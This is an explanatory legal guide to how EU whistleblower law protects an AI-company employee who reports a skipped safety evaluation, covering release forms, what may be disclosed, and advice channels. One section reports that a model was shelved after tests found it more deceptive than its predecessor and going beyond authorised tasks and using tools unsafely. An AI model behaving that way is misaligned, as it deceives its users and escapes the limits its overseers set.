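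Suppose instead that an early version of the model gave accurate answers to dangerous questions. The company added a safeguard, and the missing evaluation was meant to test whether it works. The company is about to release a model with a known dangerous ability and an untested safeguard. The breach adds to the danger because a proper evaluation could have shown that the safeguard fails, and the public will be exposed from the next day. On these facts, she would probably meet the test.

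The danger test requires no earlier report, so in this second version she could have gone to the press on 1 February. But she has a stronger case on 10 February, because by then she can prove that managers knew about the problem and refused to wait. If the AI Office had told her that it could not look at her report before the release, she could also rely on the exception for a low prospect of effective action. If managers had agreed to postpone the release, the danger would no longer be imminent and she would have no good reason to publish.

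### Can the company take the model back?

The same missing evaluation can create very different dangers, depending on how the company releases the model.

| Form of release | What the company can undo | Effect on the danger test |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access for everyone | Access to the model, but not what people have already done with it | Depends on how much harm someone could do before the company withdraws it |
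| Staged access, starting with a few vetted users | Access, before most people have it | Harder to meet during the first stage |
| Open weights | Almost nothing, once people have copied the files | Easiest to meet, if there is evidence that the model is dangerous |

With hosted access, the model runs on computers that the company controls, and customers use it over the internet. The company can switch it off within minutes or block a suspicious user, so her employer would argue that the danger is reversible. But if someone has already obtained instructions for a weapon or broken into a hospital's network, switching off the model does not undo that. The ability to withdraw access is more reassuring if the company monitors use closely enough to notice misuse quickly.

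Staged access gives everyone more time. The Code lists it as a possible safety measure, for example by starting with vetted users and gradually adding others. Under the AI Act, a model is placed on the market when it is first made available in the EU, so a release to a few paying customers could already count. The company may then have to finish its evaluations before the first stage. Suppose forty vetted customers get the model on 11 February and everyone else gets it on 11 March. The breach would occur in February, but most of the danger would begin in March, giving the AI Office four more weeks to respond. The engineer would need a specific reason to go to the press in February, such as proof that the company did not really vet the customers.

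A company that releases open weights publishes the files that make up the model, so anyone can download and run it on their own computers. The company cannot delete those copies or see what people do with them, and users can retrain the model to remove its refusals. The Code therefore requires safeguards to suit the form of release and to withstand attacks such as retraining. It also suggests not publishing the weights at first.

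This form of release best fits the Directive's phrase "irreversible damage". It also helps show that the danger is imminent, because even if an attack is a year away, 11 February is the last day on which anyone can keep the model out of an attacker's hands. An authority that finds the problem in May can order the company to stop distributing the files, but people who already have them will keep them.

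However, a model's permanent availability is harmful only if the model is. If people can already download an equally capable model, one more may add little danger. Similarly, the Code exempts a model from its security requirements if a more capable one is available for download.

The engineer also needs a breach to report, and the AI Act does not prohibit releasing a model with open weights. Article 55 applies to models with systemic risk, whether or not their weights are open, but not to a smaller model like Company B's.

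### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model also used external tools when this was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done.

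Suppose an OpenAI employee in the EU had seen these results in mid-September and gone straight to a newspaper. The results were worrying and the planned release was only weeks away, but the company had run the tests and could still act on them. Unless she knew that managers intended to release the model without fixing it, she could not easily have shown that a breach was very likely or that the danger was imminent. After 28 September, her claim would have been weaker still, because there was no longer a release date and OpenAI had done what the Code requires when a company finds a risk unacceptable.

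Other employers could cite this case as evidence that AI companies do cancel unsafe releases. That argument is reasonable when a test has gone badly and managers have not yet decided what to do. It is weak against the engineer in Paris, because her managers dropped the evaluation that might have given them a reason to stop. The case is also only one decision, made while OpenAI was under scrutiny for other incidents. If the company set a new date without fixing the problems, the danger could become imminent again. A company may also still use a model internally after shelving its public release.

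### False alarms and late warnings

If the engineer in Paris is wrong, a public warning could delay customers' access to a safe, useful product and damage the company's reputation. People might also take the next warning less seriously. If she is right but waits until after the release, the warning may come too late to prevent the harm.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the form of release matters. Suppose an early warning causes a delay that costs €20 million, whether or not the model is dangerous, and prevents all of the €2 billion of harm that releasing a dangerous model would cause. With open weights, a warning after release prevents none of this harm, so the early warning is worth its cost if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1% (€20 million divided by €2 billion). With hosted access, suppose a warning soon after release would still prevent 90% of the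 harm. The early warning then prevents only another €200 million of harm, so the chance that the model is dangerous has to be above 10%.

The calculation supports accepting weaker evidence when nobody can take the model back, although no court would decide a case this way. The danger test concerns danger to the public and does not mention the company's losses, and a real warning might not stop the release.

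Even if the engineer could already meet the danger test, she has good reason to use the first nine days for confidential reports, because a mistaken confidential report does much less harm than a mistaken article.

A late warning can still be useful. The company can withdraw a hosted model or repair the safeguard. If the weights are open, a warning can only help others protect themselves, for example by prompting companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders more carefully.

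## What may be published, to whom, and what if the route was wrong?

The engineer in Paris whose managers dropped a biological weapons evaluation may meet the danger test on the day before the release, but she still can't publish whatever she likes. Under Article 21(2) of the European Union's Directive, she escapes liability only if she had reasonable grounds to believe that disclosing the information was necessary to reveal the breach. Under Recital 91, this protection does not cover "superfluous information" revealed without such grounds.

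### What a safety warning needs to contain

The breach in her case is that the company is about to release a model without an evaluation that Article 55 of the AI Act requires. The Directive gives no examples of necessary information, so the table is an interpretation.

| Material | Necessary in a newspaper? | Necessary in a report to the AI Office? |
|---|---|---|
| The test plan and the message cancelling the evaluation | Yes, at least the relevant passages | Yes |
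| The release date | Probably | Yes |
| A summary of the early result that worried the testers | Probably | Yes |
| The model's dangerous answers, or prompts that defeat its safeguards | No | Possibly, so that the Office can repeat the test |
| The model's weights | No | Rarely, because the Office can demand access to the model |
| Plans for unrelated products | No | No |

An article can report that an early version answered dangerous questions accurately, without printing the answers. If her employer objects that even this summary reveals a danger and not the breach, she can reply that the breach is a failure to assess a risk the company knew about, and the summary shows that it knew. If she later has to convince a judge that the danger was serious, she can show the judge the unpublished details.

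The Directive does not specify how strictly to read "necessary". A company could argue that it was unnecessary to disclose any page the public could do without, but the engineer could answer that no careful newspaper would print her allegation without supporting documents. Her argument is stronger for a few relevant pages, because she needs only reasonable grounds to think them necessary. She would struggle to justify disclosing 4,000 files that she had not read.

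She should also remove irrelevant material before she gives anything to a journalist, rather than rely on an editor to do it, because recital 45 treats giving information to the media as a way of making it public. The names of junior colleagues who ran other tests, for example, would rarely help to reveal the breach.

If she publishes the cancellation message together with a plan for an unrelated product, the company could sue her over the plan but not over the message. It might also claim that it dismissed her for publishing the plan, but it would have to prove this. She should not lose all her protection for including unnecessary material, because Article 6 does not make necessity a condition for protection against retaliation.

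The test plan may be a trade secret. Article 21(7) makes its disclosure lawful if she meets the Directive's conditions, including necessity. Koivula and Koch add that the disclosure must serve the public interest, but the article does not separately require this. Under recital 97, a company that sues her must prove that she did not meet the conditions. If she brings a claim over a dismissal, she bears the initial burden of proof.

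### Protected secrets and unlawful access

Article 3 leaves the law on classified information unchanged, so someone who publishes such information cannot defend themselves by showing that the disclosure was necessary. Recital 25 describes classified information as information that the law protects from unauthorised access for security reasons. A company cannot classify a test report by marking it "top secret". But if a company works with a government laboratory to test a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons, the state may classify the results.

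Article 3 also preserves legal professional privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients. A memo from the company's lawyers warning that the release would breach Article 55 would be striking evidence, but publishing it could be unlawful. The engineer would be safer relying on the test files.

Her immunity also depends on how she obtained the files. Recital 92 gives her immunity for copying documents that she may lawfully see, even if her contract forbids it. It also covers some access that would otherwise raise only civil or employment issues, such as reading a co-worker's emails. Under Article 21(3), the immunity ends where obtaining the material was a crime in itself, such as hacking. If she guessed a manager's password to find the cancellation message, prosecutors could charge her for the intrusion, although she could still be protected for publishing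 the message.

The line between a workplace offence and a crime depends on national law, so she should be careful with anything outside her normal access. Koivula and Koch suggest photographing the screen with a personal device that has its Wi-Fi turned off, because an employer might detect a screenshot. They also warn against improperly removing or deleting files. She can tell the AI Office which saved version of a model to ask for, so she has little reason to copy the weights herself.

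### Who counts as the public?

Besides newspapers, Recital 45 of the EU directive includes online platforms, social media, elected officials, civil society organisations, trade unions, and professional and business organisations in its description of public disclosure. An engineer who sends the cancellation message to a member of the European Parliament may therefore be making a public disclosure, even if she asks the member to keep it confidential.

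This is hard to reconcile with the phrase "in the public domain" in Article 5, because a private meeting with a politician does not obviously make information public. If a court follows the recital, the engineer needs to meet one of the conditions in Article 15 before the meeting. If it follows the literal definition, the meeting may fall outside all three routes, and she may have no protection even if the danger is real. She would be safer treating the meeting as a public disclosure and meeting one of the conditions first.

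Article 3(4) preserves national rules that let workers consult their representatives or unions and that protect them from unjustified detrimental treatment for doing so. An engineer may therefore be able to ask her union representative for advice without meeting the danger test. National law determines how much confidential material she can share.

Sharing information with an outside safety researcher is a harder case. Suppose the engineer is unsure whether a test result is alarming and emails it to a friend who does safety research at a university. Her email, like a private warning to a foreign government, may fall outside all three routes. She could argue that she needed his help to prepare a report, but Article 21 protects reports and public disclosures and does not clearly cover consultation beforehand.

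The friend might claim protection as a "facilitator", which the Directive defines as a natural person who confidentially assists the reporting process "in a work-related context". A colleague of the engineer would fit this definition better than an academic with no working connection to her company. Even if the friend qualified, facilitator status would protect him against retaliation but would not expressly allow the engineer to send him company secrets.

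### Getting advice without disclosing secrets

The engineer can avoid this problem by using AIWI's *Third Opinion* to ask a question that contains nothing confidential. She would submit it through a form on the Tor network, which hides where a user is connecting from. AIWI helps to reword the question, finds independent experts who accept confidentiality terms, and passes on their answers.

In AIWI's example, Tom worries that his laboratory does not publish its model evaluations. He first asks whether it should. After talking to AIWI, he instead asks which factors should determine whether any laboratory publishes its evaluations, and what precedents exist. The experts answer over the next three weeks, and he applies their answers to facts he never told them.

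The engineer in Paris could ask when it would be acceptable to release a model with an untested safeguard against dangerous biology questions. AIWI advises insiders to consider whether a knowledgeable colleague who read the question could identify the source. A vaguer question is safer but may get a less useful answer.

AIWI does not promise complete anonymity, a correct answer or even a willing expert. It also deletes conversations after 21 days of inactivity, so the engineer should keep a copy of any answer that supports her concern. The answer could later help to show that her belief was reasonable, though it would not prove that her account of the facts was accurate.

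If she needs advice on the documents themselves, a lawyer is usually safer than a researcher, because professional secrecy covers what she tells the lawyer. AIWI can connect insiders with legally privileged support organisations and, where the law permits, introduce its technical experts to them. It says most insiders seek support far too late.

Another service, Psst, lets people store encrypted information in a digital "safe". According to Koivula and Koch, users can ask for free legal advice or choose to hear from Psst only if others raise similar concerns. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that Psst advised Attaullah Baig, WhatsApp's former head of security, and helped him find an employment lawyer for his lawsuit against Meta. Under the Directive, storing company documents with a civil society organisation might count as public disclosure, so an employee in the EU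 should ask for legal advice before uploading any.

Public bodies can also help. Article 20 requires Member States to provide access to free, independent advice. Koivula and Koch list Germany's Federal Office of Justice, which advises people on protection before they report, and Ireland's Protected Disclosures Commissioner, which has a procedure for asking whether a disclosure would qualify. Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI* says the AI Office's channel also gives advice about the process. The Office has an important advantage over an outside researcher because the Directive protects people who give the Office information on a breach.

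### Warnings that reveal no breach

An employee can also warn the public without disclosing anything about her company's conduct. The Right to Warn letter of June 2024 did this by calling for better protection in general. Such a warning is not a "public disclosure" under the Directive because it contains no information on breaches.

A more personal example is Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. The Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) quotes his claim that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

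Coxon accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, but he did not identify a rule that either had broken. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, calls him a whistleblower, yet reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners or skip oversight steps. *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, in International Business Times Australia, reports that he also told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction.

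The Directive would probably not protect an employee in Paris who made the same statement, because a general fear about future conduct is not information on a breach.

She might not need the Directive if she only gave her opinion, but she could need it if she revealed confidential information. Coxon told WIRED that "endgame" and "crunch time" were phrases he had heard from colleagues at Anthropic. An employer might claim that repeating private conversations breaks a duty of confidentiality. The Directive would not protect against this claim if the conversations revealed no breach, though national law on free expression might.

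Adding a single fact can change the legal position. If the employee in Paris wrote that her company was racing recklessly and had cancelled a required evaluation to meet Thursday's release date, she would be disclosing information on a breach and would need to meet one of the conditions in Article 15. She should decide whether she is making such a disclosure before she posts, especially if she is writing in anger on the day she resigns.

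### What a wrong choice costs

Choosing between the company and an authority carries little legal risk. Going public too early is much riskier.

The engineer does not lose her protection by making a reasonable mistake about the danger, even if later tests show that the untested safeguard works. Recital 101 creates some doubt because it preserves remedies under general national law for people harmed by inaccurate information. But Article 21(7) excludes liability for a disclosure that meets the Directive's conditions, and a recital cannot override an article.

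She loses protection for the publication if she meets none of the conditions in Article 15, even if every word is true. For example, she might reveal that an evaluation is missing without first reporting it, and with no reason to think that the model is dangerous or that an authority would be ineffective. If the company dismisses her for publishing, the court will not presume unlawful retaliation under the Directive. She also cannot use Article 21(7) as a defence if the company sues her for disclosing trade secrets. She may have to rely on more generous national rules or on human rights case law.

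An earlier report stays protected even if a later public disclosure is not. If she told the AI Office on Tuesday and a newspaper on Wednesday, the company still may not punish her for contacting the Office. It would probably say it was reacting only to the article, so she should keep any evidence that managers knew about the report and objected to it.

She can also report to an authority after publishing, but this does not correct the earlier mistake. Submitting a copy of the newspaper article might give her no new protection, because its contents are already public, so she should include evidence that the article left out.

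Someone who knowingly publishes false information has no protection and faces penalties under Article 23, as well as possible claims for compensation. An honest error does not lead to these penalties, even if the person was too careless to qualify for protection. Recital 32 also denies protection to people who deliberately report misleading information. An engineer could mislead the public with accurate sentences if she published an alarming result from a version without safeguards and hid the fact that the version customers use refuses the same requests.

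### Publishing anonymously

Under Article 6(3), an engineer who publishes anonymously can still claim protection on the same conditions as anyone else if her employer identifies her. But anonymity makes retaliation harder to prove, because she must show that she was the source before a court will presume that the disclosure caused her dismissal. She could keep dated copies of her messages to the journalist where her employer cannot find them.

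If the company wrongly suspects another tester of speaking to the newspaper and dismisses him, he may be able to claim protection under Article 4, which covers colleagues who could suffer retaliation. He might find it hard to prove his connection with an anonymous source, who might have to reveal her identity to help him.

If she names herself in a public disclosure, an authority that had kept her name secret might no longer have to do so. Under recital 82, the protection of confidentiality should not apply where a person has intentionally revealed their identity in this way. She is still protected against retaliation, and she can more easily prove that her employer knew what she had done. The recital applies only to intentional disclosure, so an authority should continue to protect her identity if a journalist names her by mistake or a hidden label in a published file exposes her.
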